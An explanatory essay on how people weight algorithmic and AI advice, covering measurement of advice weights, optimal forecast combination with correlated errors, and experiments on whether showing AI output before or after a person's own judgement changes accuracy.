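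In these experiments, the computer set the distance, so a large gap didn't mean that the student knew something special, though at work it might. If the planner's estimate is far below the forecast because she has heard about the café's closure, she has a good reason to give the forecast little weight. But she may give it the same low weight only because she dislikes moving far from her first estimate.

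### Problems in measuring the weight

Small distances between the initial estimate and the advice can produce extreme weights, so researchers often exclude cases below some minimum distance. This can raise the average weight, because people are most likely to keep their own number when the advice is close to it.

Schultze and colleagues follow the common practice of changing values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0. Such values are rare, so in most experiments this has little effect on the average, but it can change how the data are interpreted. A planner who remembers a promotion and goes past the forecast then looks like someone who adopted it, and one who hears bad news and moves away from the forecast looks like someone who ignored it. The dual-hurdle model would count them as an adopter and a decliner. Changing the values also removes evidence that the planners may have known something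 the algorithm did not. Such cases may be more common at work than in a laboratory, where students answering general-knowledge questions seldom have new information of their own.

The choice with the largest effect can be how to summarise many cases. One method calculates a weight for each case and takes the average. Another fits a single regression line to all the revisions,

F − J = w(A − J) + error

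and finds the w that makes the squared errors as small as possible. The regression weight is also an average of the weights in the individual cases, but it counts each one in proportion to the square of the distance:

w = Σ(A − J)²wᵢ / Σ(A − J)²

where wᵢ is the weight in each case. Suppose a planner moves 2 units when the forecast is 10 away and 30 units when it is 50 away. Her weights are 0.2 and 0.6, which average 0.4. The regression gives (100 × 0.2 + 2,500 × 0.6) / 2,600 = 0.58, because the case with the larger gap counts 25 times as much.

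*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* gives both figures for the same data. In the experiment, 69 participants played city managers and made forecasts, such as the number of applications to a grant programme. They then saw a number that supposedly came from the city's own decision-support system (the "enterprise AI"), a personal AI assistant or a human expert, though the researchers had fixed all the numbers in advance. Each participant completed two rounds with each source.

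| Source of the advice | Weight by regression | Average of individual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

Participants relied on the enterprise AI most when reliance was measured by regression, but least when it was measured by averaging. Whether they discounted advice at all also depends on the method, since every regression weight is above 0.5 and every average is below it. For the averages, the researchers left out rounds where the advice was less than five units from the participant's own forecast and limited weights to the range from 0 to 1, but other rules changed the averages by 0.03 at most. The difference must therefore arise because participants tended to give advice more weight when it was far from their own forecast. A few large gaps can strongly influence a regression. When the researchers added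 five more participants, the regression weight for the enterprise AI rose from 0.65 to 0.70.

Neither ranking shows which source people trust most. The confidence intervals for the regression weights overlap heavily, the differences between the averages could be due to chance, and each source came with different forecasting tasks. The average of individual weights describes a typical case, while the regression weight is more useful for predicting final estimates when large disagreements matter most. If the weight changes with distance, neither number describes behaviour well, and it would be better to report how the weight changes.

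Regression does have the advantage of handling several advisors at once. When participants saw both AIs, the fitted weights were 0.35 on their own forecast, 0.37 on the enterprise AI's and 0.28 on the personal AI's. The researchers wanted these weights so that an organisation could adjust its own advice to allow for what employees will hear from a personal AI.

They tested a crude version of this in later rounds. They knew the true answer, so they set the enterprise AI's number as far from it as the personal AI's, but on the opposite side. Averaging the two would have given exactly the right answer. Participants' final forecasts were still off by 24.9 units on average, compared with 30.3 when the enterprise advice was unadjusted, and the difference was small enough to be chance. The error remained partly because participants also kept using their own forecasts. The weights fitted to the earlier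 rounds also predicted individuals badly, missing their final forecasts in the adjusted rounds by an average of 30.2 units.

### Telling differences between people from differences between cases

A single set of weights can fail in this way because people differ from each other, because each person treats different cases differently, or both. Suppose ten planners each see the same ten forecasts, and they adopt the forecast in 40 of the 100 cases and ignore it in the other 60. Four planners might always adopt the forecast while six never do. All ten might adopt the same four forecasts and ignore the other six. Or each planner might adopt four forecasts at random. The average weight is 0.4 in all three situations, but only in the second could the planners be responding to something about the cases. If a researcher has just one case from each planner, all three situations can produce the same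 data.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* illustrates how repeated cases help. In some rounds, participants could see the personal AI's advice only by typing a code within a time limit. With four-character codes, they obtained the advice in 51% of rounds. If everyone had had the same chance in every round, about 17 of the 69 participants would have obtained it in neither of the two rounds, 34 in one and 18 in both. The actual numbers were 28, 12 and 29. Most participants got the advice both times or not at all, which suggests lasting differences between people. But what participants did in one round may also have influenced what they did in the next, and two rounds are too few to rule that out.

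To separate the two kinds of variation, a researcher needs each person's estimates on many cases, recorded before the advice appears. Schultze and colleagues had 60 rounds per student, enough for their statistical model to fit a separate curve for each student. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* had only two rounds per source, so it had to pool its participants. Everyone should also see the same cases, in different orders, so that the difficulty of a case isn't mistaken for a person's stubbornness. Repeating a few cases helps too, because a planner who gives the advice a weight of 0.2 one day and 0.6 another for the same pair of numbers is being inconsistent, which could otherwise look like sensitivity to the case.

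The researcher also has to record what differs between the cases, including the distance between the initial estimate and the advice, because people's weights change with distance even when they have no private information. In the most informative comparison, the same person would see two cases with the same initial estimate and advice but have useful private information in only one. If she gives the advice the same weight in both, she is weighting it naïvely, whether she averages or chooses.

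## How much weight should the algorithm get?

If the planner had to give the algorithm the same weight every month, the best weight would depend on how far her estimates and the algorithm's forecasts each usually miss, and how often both miss in the same direction. In 1969, Bates and Granger studied this problem for a pair of forecasts. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) describes their example, in which two statistical models predicted the passenger miles flown in 1953.

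### The best weight for a pair of estimates

The simplest version assumes that neither source is biased, meaning neither tends to be too high or too low. Yaniv describes an estimate as the truth plus a constant bias plus random error. Averaging shrinks the random error but can't remove a bias that both sources share. If the planner knows that her estimates run 10 units too high on average, she should first subtract 10.

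Let sJ and sA be the standard deviations of the planner's and the algorithm's errors, which measure how widely the errors spread around zero. Let r be the correlation between the planner's errors and the algorithm's, which is 0 if they are unrelated and close to 1 if they nearly always rise and fall together.

The final estimate is F = (1 − w)J + wA, so its error is the same mixture of the two errors. Its mean squared error is

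MSE(w) = (1 − w)²sJ² + w²sA² + 2w(1 − w)·r·sJ·sA

The error is smallest where the slope of this curve is zero:

−2(1 − w)sJ² + 2w·sA² + 2(1 − 2w)·r·sJ·sA = 0

Solving for w gives the best weight:

w* = (sJ² − r·sJ·sA) / (sJ² + sA² − 2r·sJ·sA)

Suppose sJ = 20, sA = 10 and the errors are unrelated. Then w* = 400/500 = 0.8. The mean squared error is 0.04 × 400 + 0.64 × 100 = 80, so the typical error is √80 ≈ 8.9 units. This is below the algorithm's typical error of 10, so including the planner's estimate helps even though she is only half as accurate. But if she gives the algorithm a weight of 0.37, the average for neutrally described advice, her typical error is 13.1, and she would do better to copy the forecast. A weight of 0.37 would be optimal only if her typical error alone were 7.7.

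She doesn't need to find the best weight exactly. In this example, the formula for the error simplifies to

MSE(w) = 80 + 500(w − 0.8)²

so a weight of 0.7 or 0.9 raises the typical error only from 8.9 to 9.2. Any weight between 0.6 and 1 does better than the algorithm alone. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) makes the point more generally: two sets of weights must differ surprisingly much before the difference in the resulting forecasts is meaningful.

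The same formula covers advice that averages several people's estimates. If n people are each as accurate as the judge and everyone's errors are independent, their average has an error variance of sJ²/n, and the best weight for it is n/(n + 1). *Utility and use of accuracy cues in social learning of crowd preferences* calls this a well-known ideal rule. The algorithm in the experiment by Logg and colleagues drew on 314 people's estimates, so the rule gives a weight of 0.997, which is why they could treat the right weight as 1.

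A company can also estimate w* from its records if planners write down their initial estimates before seeing the forecast. It fits a line through zero that predicts actual sales minus J from A minus J. The slope is the weight the algorithm should have received. The regression in the previous section used the planner's final estimate in place of actual sales, so it measured the weight she gave the algorithm.

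*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) provides data for comparing the two. In the experiment, 89 people estimated the proportions of blue and orange in a display. On most trials, they then saw a computer's recommendation, estimated again and learned the correct answer. The computer drew its recommendations at random around the truth, so its errors were unrelated to the participants'. The recommendations were within 1.5 percentage points of the truth at first, then could be up to 10 points off for 20 trials, and then became accurate again.

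| Advice | Average error of first estimate | Average error of advice | Weight given | Approximate best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.06 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Poor | 2.91 | 5.00 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Accurate again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.93 |

The last column is approximate because it applies the formula to average errors instead of standard deviations and treats all participants as equally accurate. Even so, participants clearly changed their weights in the right direction, but not by enough. They gave accurate advice far too little weight and poor advice perhaps slightly too much. In the first phase, their final estimates were off by 1.58 points on average, about twice as much as if they had copied every recommendation.

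### When both make the same mistakes

The planner and the algorithm both study the shop's sales records, so a misleading month will probably mislead both of them. With sJ = 20 and sA = 10, this overlap changes the best weight considerably:

| Correlation of errors (r) | Best weight (w*) | Best final estimate (J = 150, A = 200) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 190 | 8.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 194 | 9.7 |
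| 0.5 | 1 | 200 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | 217 | 8.9 |

If the planner's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the algorithm's, her estimate adds no useful information. Her errors have twice the standard deviation of the algorithm's, so when the algorithm is 10 units too high, she is also 10 units too high on average (0.5 × 2 × 10). Her estimate amounts to the algorithm's forecast plus random error, so she should leave the forecast unchanged.

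When the correlation between the two errors is above 0.5, the best final estimate lies outside the interval between the planner's estimate and the algorithm's. At a correlation of 0.8, when the algorithm is 10 too low, the planner is on average 16 too low. An estimate from her that is below the algorithm's therefore suggests that the algorithm is too low as well, and the best final estimate is above the algorithm's. In this example, if she estimates 150, the best order is 217.

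Few planners would move past the algorithm's forecast, away from their own estimate, and they'd usually be right not to. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang studied negative weights in forecast combinations. An estimate gets a negative weight when the best answer lies beyond the other estimate. This happens when forecasts are highly correlated and similarly accurate, which also makes the estimated weights very unstable. Suppose the planner's typical error is 11 and the algorithm's is 10. If the correlation is 0.85, the best weight on the algorithm is 0.81. If it is 0.95, the best weight is 1.38. A fairly small error in the estimated correlation can therefore move the calculated answer from between the two numbers to well past the algorithm's forecast. Radchenko and colleagues found that setting negative weights to zero makes the weights less variable and improves the combined forecast. *When Does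 Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which weights that can go below zero may cancel shared errors but can be unstable.

Combining estimates without accounting for correlation between their errors can make the result less accurate than the best single estimate. *Governed Human-AI Prioritization Under Uncertainty* (2026) simulated combining several estimators, weighting each in inverse proportion to its mean squared error, which is the best rule only if their errors are unrelated. With unrelated errors, the combination was 42.2% more accurate than the best single estimator. The advantage fell to 15.4% at a correlation of 0.4 and 4.4% at 0.6. At 0.8, the combination was 4.8% worse than the best estimator, though weights fitted by regression, which can account for the correlation, were still 1.7% better. The exact percentages depend on the artificial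 data, but the decline follows from the mathematics.

More advisors won't solve the problem if they all make similar mistakes. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) gives the error variance for the average of n equally accurate estimates whose errors all have correlation r with each other:

s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

When errors correlate at r = 0.5, the average of four estimates has 62.5% of the error variance of one, and averaging an unlimited number would only halve the variance. A second forecasting package trained on the same sales records may therefore help the planner less than a phone call to the café. She could learn something from the call that isn't in the records, which would make her errors less correlated with the algorithm's.

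### When nobody knows who is better

A planner who has just started work doesn't know sJ, sA or r. Averaging the two estimates equally is sensible because it protects her against relying on the wrong one. If the typical errors are 20 and 10 and she picks a source by tossing a coin, her mean squared error is (400 + 100)/2 = 250. If she averages and the errors are uncorrelated, it is (400 + 100)/4 = 125. Even at a correlation of 0.5, it is 175. For any pair of sources, equal averaging has a mean squared error no higher than the coin toss.

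Many people don't see the benefit of averaging estimates. In *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (Larrick and Soll, 2006), participants often concluded that the average of two people's estimates would be no more accurate than the average person. That would be true only if the truth never lay between the two estimates. Participants made this mistake less often when they saw or assumed that the truth often lay between them.

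A planner who has some idea whether she or the algorithm is more accurate might prefer to choose one estimate instead of averaging. Whether she should depends on Soll and Larrick's three factors: how easily she can identify the better source, how much better it is, and how much the two overlap. Suppose again that her typical error is 20, the algorithm's is 10, and the errors are unrelated. If she always picked the algorithm, her mean squared error would be 100, which beats the 125 from averaging. But if she has a probability p of picking the better source, her expected squared error is 100p + 400(1 − p). This is below 125 only when p is above about 0.92, so she should average unless she is nearly certain which source is better.

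If the algorithm's typical error is 15 instead of 10, averaging gives a mean squared error of about 156, compared with 225 for the algorithm alone. She should therefore average even if she knows that the algorithm is better. When the two errors are unrelated, averaging is better as long as the larger error variance is less than 3 times the smaller, which means the larger typical error is less than about 1.7 times the smaller. Correlation between the errors makes averaging less useful. With typical errors of 20 and 15 and a correlation of 0.5, averaging gives 231, slightly worse than the algorithm alone. A shared bias has a similar effect because averaging doesn't remove it.

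Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, added the option of weighting the two estimates by how accurate they seem. They note that in more than 30% of cases in Soll and Larrick's own experiments, participants neither chose one estimate nor averaged the two equally. If the planner knew both error variances, weighting would never do worse than averaging or choosing. Bednarik and Schultze examined what happens when she misjudges them.

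They found that when one source is clearly better, weighting beats averaging even if the judge makes fairly large mistakes about how much better it is. If her typical error is 50% larger than the advisor's, she can over- or underestimate the difference in ability by 50% and still do better by weighting. In the example with errors of 20 and 10, any weight on the algorithm between 0.5 and 1 beats equal averaging, so the planner only has to recognise which source is better. If the errors are 11 and 10, only weights between 0.5 and about 0.6 beat averaging, and even the best weight, 0.55, only reduces the typical error from 7.43 to 7.40.

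Misjudging the sources' relative accuracy does the most harm when the judge chooses one estimate outright. Suppose the planner and the algorithm are equally accurate, but she thinks her own error variance is a quarter of the algorithm's. If she chooses, she keeps her own estimate and gains nothing. If she weights the estimates by their perceived accuracy, she gives the algorithm a weight of 0.2 and cuts her error variance by 32%, compared with 50% for equal averaging. Bednarik and Schultze found that choosing beats weighting only when one source is far better and the judge correctly identifies it but greatly underestimates its lead. They also tested a mixed strategy, in which the judge averages until one source seems three times as accurate and then chooses it. Weighting did better in a wide range of situations, mainly because the mixed strategy sometimes led the judge to choose when she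 should have averaged.

These results assume that the estimates are unbiased and their errors are unrelated. The second assumption is doubtful for a planner and an algorithm that use the same records. If they tend to err in the same direction, a clearly better algorithm deserves more weight than Bednarik and Schultze's formula gives it.

People who combine economic forecasts have often found that records of past accuracy don't help them set better weights, although they should. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that simple averages have repeatedly beaten more sophisticated weights. Stock and Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004. Most explanations attribute it to errors in estimating the weights. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes Smith and Wallis's version, in which equal weights can do better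 when the best weights are close to equal, because the small gain from unequal weights doesn't make up for the estimation error.

A rough calculation shows how many records the planner would need if the errors are unrelated, normally distributed and constant in size. With typical errors of 20 and 10, weights estimated from about four months of records would, on average, be more accurate than equal weights. With typical errors of 11 and 10, she'd need about 110 months, and the company may well have replaced the algorithm or the planner by then. Bednarik and Schultze add that a judge with one advisor has only one weight to estimate, so she runs less risk than an economist who combines dozens of forecasts. The puzzle is therefore a good reason to average when two sources seem about equally accurate, but it doesn't justify ignoring an algorithm that has been twice as accurate for years.

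### From one case to many

So far the planner has used one weight for every month. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, examine what happens when the better source varies from case to case. In their example, doctors grade the severity of a disease with the help of an algorithm, and there are two equally common types of patient. The table shows how many grades each is off by:

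| Who makes the estimate | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Doctor who gives the algorithm 0.1 for type 1 and 0.9 for type 2 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Doctor who gives the algorithm 0.75 for type 1 and 0.25 for type 2 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Both doctors who use the algorithm give it an average weight of 0.5. The one who trusts it for the wrong patients does worse than either source alone, while the one who trusts it for the right patients almost matches the algorithm. In another example, the doctor and the algorithm have the same average errors as before, but each is much better on one type of patient than on the other. With the same weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the average error falls to 0.45, which is lower than either source's.

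Donahue and colleagues prove a condition for beating both. Let H and A* be the average errors of the human and the algorithm, and suppose the algorithm's is lower. The combination beats the algorithm only if

(H − A*) × (average weight on the human) < covariance

where the covariance measures how closely the weight on the human follows the human's advantage in each case. In the example with an average error of 0.45, the left side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and the covariance is 0.175. The difference of 0.05 is exactly the gain over the algorithm. A constant weight has a covariance of zero, so in their model it can never beat both sources.

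This seems to contradict the planner's result, where a constant weight of 0.8 gave a typical error of 8.9 when the algorithm's was 10. The results differ because Donahue and colleagues assume that, for each type of case, the combined error lies between the human's and the algorithm's. That assumption is too strict for numerical forecasts because it rules out errors that cancel. A planner using a constant weight can beat both her own forecast and the algorithm's if their errors differ enough, but she may still lose a lot of accuracy by using the same weight for every case.

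It is possible to measure that loss without ruling out cancellation. The following split is original algebra worked out here, not a result from a published paper. In case i, let dᵢ = Aᵢ − Jᵢ be the distance from the planner's initial estimate to the algorithm's forecast, and let wᵢ* be the weight that would have given exactly the right answer. With a constant weight w, her final estimate is Jᵢ + w·dᵢ, but the right answer is Jᵢ + wᵢ*·dᵢ. Her error is (w − wᵢ*)dᵢ, and the sum of her squared errors is

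S(w) = Σdᵢ²(w − wᵢ*)²

Now let w̄ be the average of the best weights, with each case counted in proportion to its squared distance:

w̄ = Σdᵢ²wᵢ* / Σdᵢ²

Writing w − wᵢ* as (w − w̄) + (w̄ − wᵢ*) and multiplying out the square gives

S(w) = (w − w̄)²Σdᵢ² + 2(w − w̄)Σdᵢ²(w̄ − wᵢ*) + Σdᵢ²(wᵢ* − w̄)²

The definition of w̄ makes the middle term zero, which leaves

S(w) = (w − w̄)²Σdᵢ² + Σdᵢ²(wᵢ* − w̄)²

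The first part is the error from the wrong average level of trust, and it disappears when w = w̄. The second part comes from the spread of the best weights and doesn't contain w, so no constant weight can reduce it.

Suppose that in each of two months the planner's initial estimate is 180 and the algorithm's forecast is 200, so d = 20. In the first month she has misread the records and the shop sells 200, so the best weight is 1. In the second she knows that a regular customer is away and the shop sells 180, so the best weight is 0. With a constant weight of 0.3, she orders 186 both times. Her errors are 14 and 6, and their squares add up to 196 + 36 = 232.

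The average of the best weights is 0.5, and Σd² is 400 + 400 = 800. The wrong level of trust accounts for 0.2² × 800 = 32, and the spread of the best weights accounts for 400 × 0.25 + 400 × 0.25 = 200. If someone persuades her to trust the algorithm more, she can remove the 32 by ordering 190 in both months. She can remove the other 200 only by telling the months apart. Without trusting the algorithm more on average, she could still reduce the total from 232 to 64 by giving it a weight of 0.6 in the first month and 0 in the second.

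In real data, no one could remove all of the second part, because the best weights are calculated from actual outcomes, which include luck. If the planner couldn't have known about the customer's absence, she had no way to tell the months apart in advance. She also can't remove the 80 in the earlier formula, 80 + 500(w − 0.8)², which is the average contribution from the spread of the best weights. In that model, neither estimate contains any clue to which months suit the algorithm, so a constant 0.8 is the best she can do. Private information can provide such clues, and its quality limits how much of the second part she can remove.

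A company might try to correct for discounting by averaging the planner's final figure with the algorithm's forecast again. *Recursive Organization Improvement* analyses this arrangement for independent errors. If the planner gives the algorithm a weight of w, the second averaging raises it to (1 + w)/2. When the planner's typical error is 20 and the algorithm's is 10, this raises a weight of 0.37 to 0.685 and reduces the typical error of the final figure from 13.1 to 9.3. The improvement is large and takes little effort, but the company applies the same correction to every case. If the planner had correctly ordered 200 in the first month and 180 in the second, the company would have changed her 180 to 190 and added a squared error of 100.

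## What changes when the algorithm's number comes first?

Suppose the planner's software shows her the forecast of 200 before she makes her own estimate. Anchor-and-adjust predicts that her order will be closer to the forecast than if she had written down 150 first, even though she knows the same things in both cases.

Two recent experiments found an effect of this kind. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people saw a high or low number either before or after some background information, then estimated a quantity. Their estimates were closer to the number when it came first. The distance between the estimate and the number then averaged 51% of the distance between the number and the truth, compared with 68% when the number came after the background. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries affected people's ratings more when people read them before user reviews than after. The user reviews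 had the same influence in either position.

### Why people stop adjusting too soon

Epley and Gilovich argue that adjusting takes effort, so people stop at the first plausible value. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *Deciding Fast and Slow* that Epley and Gilovich also argue that time pressure and mental load contribute to this early stopping. If so, a planner with thirty forecasts to approve before lunch is likely to stay closer to the algorithm's numbers than one with three.

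Lieder and colleagues (2018) argue that stopping early can be a rational trade-off between accuracy and time. Suppose the planner starts at the forecast of 200 and would reach 150 with unlimited time, and each minute of thought closes half the remaining gap. She moves to 175, then to 162.5, and a third minute would take her to about 156. If a minute is worth spending only when it moves the order by at least 10 units, she should stop at 162.5, even though her order is still too close to the forecast.

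Anchoring can also happen without adjusting. If the planner asks herself whether the shop could sell 200 units, she may remember the month of the street festival and forget the slow months. Considering a number makes evidence that fits it easier to recall, which psychologists call selective accessibility. More time might not help her much if she spends it thinking about the festival.

Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people also avoid adjustments that feel extreme. In *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2019), they varied the largest adjustment participants could make. People were less likely to adjust by at least 6 units when the maximum was 6 than when it was 15. If this applies at work, a planner may be more reluctant to take 35 off the forecast when her software allows changes of up to 40 than when it allows changes of up to 100.

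These explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. A company could give planners more time, ask them why the forecast might be wrong, or allow larger changes.

### Pushing away from good advice

All four explanations imply that people who see advice first will stay too close to it. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) tested this in five studies and found instead that people moved away from good advice when they saw it first.

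The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes one of the experiments, in which 605 people online guessed the age of a person in a photograph. They could earn a small bonus for guessing within three years of the correct age. Half saw the advice before they saw the photograph. The others guessed first, then saw the advice and could revise their guess. The researchers told everyone that the advice was another participant's answer, but it was the median guess of a separate group.

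In all five studies, people who saw the advice first gave fewer estimates close to it than people who guessed first and then revised. The second study traced this "push-away" effect to lower confidence in the advice. In the third, people who saw the advice first were more likely to judge it unfavourably and to look for additional cues. The fifth study used the classic anchoring procedure and found the same effect when the anchor was a median.

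A person who guesses 41 and then sees advice of 40 can take the agreement as a sign that both numbers are about right. Schultze and colleagues found that advice close to people's own estimates makes them more confident. But a person who sees the 40 before the photograph hasn't made a guess that the advice could confirm. She studies the face for signs that the man is older or younger than 40, and she will probably find some.

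Simple anchoring doesn't easily explain this. Many participants would have come close to the median of other people's guesses without help. If they had started there and adjusted too little, they should have ended up very close to it, but they moved too far from it.

Comparing average orders can hide the effect of showing the forecast first. Suppose two planners write down their own estimates, 198 and 202, then see a forecast of 200 and order what they wrote. If they see the forecast first instead, one looks for reasons to go lower and orders 190, while the other looks for reasons to go higher and orders 210. The average order is 200 in both cases, but if the shop sells 200, the planners' average error rises from 2 units to 10. Studies of anchoring often use extreme numbers, from which nearly everyone adjusts in the same direction, so the adjustments don't cancel out.

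Anchoring did appear when the advice was bad. In an experiment with 1,232 people, some participants received advice that was far too low or far too high, such as an age estimate of 20 or 60 for a man of 40. People who saw the advice first were less accurate than people who guessed first, whether the advice was good or bad. They stayed too close to bad advice and moved too far away from good advice. However, both groups did better than people who got no advice, so a company that can only show the forecast first is still better off showing it.

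Both results may occur because people who start from someone else's number feel they ought to change it by a moderate amount, whether it is nearly right or wildly wrong. The experiments don't establish this explanation. The results also may not apply fully to algorithms, because participants thought the advice came from another participant. A planner who knows the forecast has a good record may see less need to improve on it.

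Thinking first can also make the advice less independent. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, propose that people who have thought about a decision are more likely to tell their advisors what they think. This doesn't matter for forecasting software that never receives the planner's estimate, but it could matter for a chatbot.

### Experiments with AI advice

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the timing of AI advice on 19 veterinary radiologists. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI gave a confidence score for each finding and flagged those scoring 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the output and could revise it.

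| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a provisional diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that radiologists identified | 71% | 65% |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |

*Only findings on which radiologists usually agree.

The difference in overall agreement looks small partly because most findings were absent from most X-rays, so agreement was high anyway. The flags' effect is clearer around the 60% threshold. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start identified 20% of the findings with scores just below the threshold and 48% of those just above. The other group identified 25% and 40%. The AI's confidence hardly changes across the threshold, so the larger jump suggests that the flag itself had more influence on radiologists who saw it from the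 start.

Those who had already made a diagnosis revised 70 of 10,560 judgements, and only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, and they found the AI less useful.

The AI was 94% accurate overall, so radiologists who followed it more should have become more accurate. They improved very little because they followed it more when it was wrong as well as when it was right. With only 19 participants, the experiment couldn't reliably detect small differences in accuracy. Fogliato and colleagues also note that one of their earlier experiments, with lay participants, found no difference between the two orders.

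Rastogi and colleagues always showed the AI's answer first and varied how long people had to think. In their first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a course. After 15 practice cases, they made 36 predictions with help from an AI, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. The researchers had reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions, choosing cases of medium difficulty in which participants had a fair chance of spotting the error. Participants disagreed with these wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other cases, they disagreed about 10% of the time, however long they had.

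This fits the idea that adjusting takes effort, although the trend was only just statistically significant. The second experiment gives it less support. It had 479 participants, who could see three facts about each student that the AI did not use. People had the best chance of correcting the AI when it was wrong and had low confidence. The table shows how accurate they were in those cases:

| Condition | Time per case | Accuracy when the AI was wrong and unsure |
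|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI, same time for every case | 18 seconds | 36.4% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure | 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 25 seconds | 43.8% |

Seven extra seconds alone made almost no difference. Participants did somewhat better when they also learned that the AI was unsure, but still much worse than people who had never seen its answer. Across all cases, accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group, with or without the AI, so the AI's correct answers helped participants about as much as its wrong answers hurt them.

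A more recent trial did not clearly favour either order. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 doctors difficult cases to diagnose with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who consulted it from the start scored 85% on average, and those who first wrote down their own answers scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Both groups scored higher than the 75% that doctors achieved with conventional resources such as Google and medical databases.

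However, the AI's advice differed between the two groups. Doctors who worked first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The system was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it often didn't. *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, from The Brighter Side of News, describes a check of 58 cases. All three of the doctor's initial diagnoses overlapped with the AI's output in 48% of the cases where the AI came second, compared with 3% where it came first. Doctors who worked first may therefore have taken the AI's agreement as confirmation when it partly reflected their own answers. The trial would have been a better test of order if the system had finished its analysis before receiving the doctor's answers.

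*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies by Liu and colleagues, in which clinicians did better when they considered AI output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. This also gives some reason to doubt that doctors should always go first. When the AI is more accurate than they are, as it often was in these experiments, a procedure that makes them stick to their own answers can cause more errors than it prevents.

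### Is following an AI's advice a bias?

Economist Jason Collins thinks "anchoring bias" is the wrong name for what Rastogi and colleagues found. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases in which it was. But it was right in only 58% of the test cases in the first experiment and about 60% in the second. In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Collins (2025) argues that participants had good reason to follow the AI if they believed the researchers, and that doing so was not a bias just because it sometimes led them to the wrong answer.

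A short calculation supports him. In the second experiment, people working alone were right about 62% of the time. Suppose that their errors are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is right 85% of the time, then whenever the two disagree on a pass-or-fail question, the probability that the AI is right is

(0.85 × 0.38) / (0.85 × 0.38 + 0.15 × 0.62) = 0.78

so a participant who believed the 85% should have given way. With the AI's real accuracy of 60%, the same formula gives 0.48, and she would have done about as well by tossing a coin. Much of the harm could therefore have come from the false claim about accuracy.

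Collins adds that disagreement with the AI is a poor measure of adjustment. A participant who starts from the AI's answer and tries to move away from it can produce the same data as one who defers to the AI unless she sees a clear reason not to. He also thinks people usually adjust too much. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments, and Collins notes that people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone.

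Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) provide another example of his point in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's prediction. The prediction influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, which Rosbach and colleagues call a moderate anchoring effect. But they also say that giving independent advice a weight of 50% is generally rational, and the AI generally made the experts more accurate.

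The experts relied on the AI more under time pressure, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as stronger anchoring. But time pressure also made the experts less accurate when they worked alone, so it may have been sensible to give their own estimates less weight and rely more on the AI. In about 7% of cases, an expert dropped a correct assessment for the AI's wrong one, but anyone who gives weight to imperfect advice will sometimes do that.

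The two-week gap can also make an expert appear to use the AI's prediction when she ignores it. Suppose she looks at the image afresh and makes new errors unrelated to her earlier ones. If her errors and the AI's are also unrelated and equally large, her second estimate will on average fall halfway between her first estimate and the AI's prediction, because both of those are scattered around the truth. She would appear to give the AI a weight of 0.5. In reality, some of her errors would repeat, so the false weight would be smaller. Measuring it would take a comparison group that did the task twice without the AI.

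Collins's objection doesn't explain the effect of order, though. By the end, both groups of radiologists had the same X-rays and AI output, so if they had judged only by the evidence, they should have agreed with the AI equally often. They didn't, so at least one group gave the AI the wrong weight, but we can't tell which from the difference alone. The AI was more accurate overall, so the doctors who diagnosed first may well have trusted it too little.

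To separate anchoring from sensible reliance, a researcher needs to know how much weight the number deserves. One approach is to have a comparable group make estimates without advice, then use their errors and the algorithm's to calculate the best weight. The researcher can measure the actual weight without asking for an initial estimate, by randomly showing different numbers to people with the same case:

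weight = (average final estimate with the high number − average final estimate with the low number) / (high number − low number)

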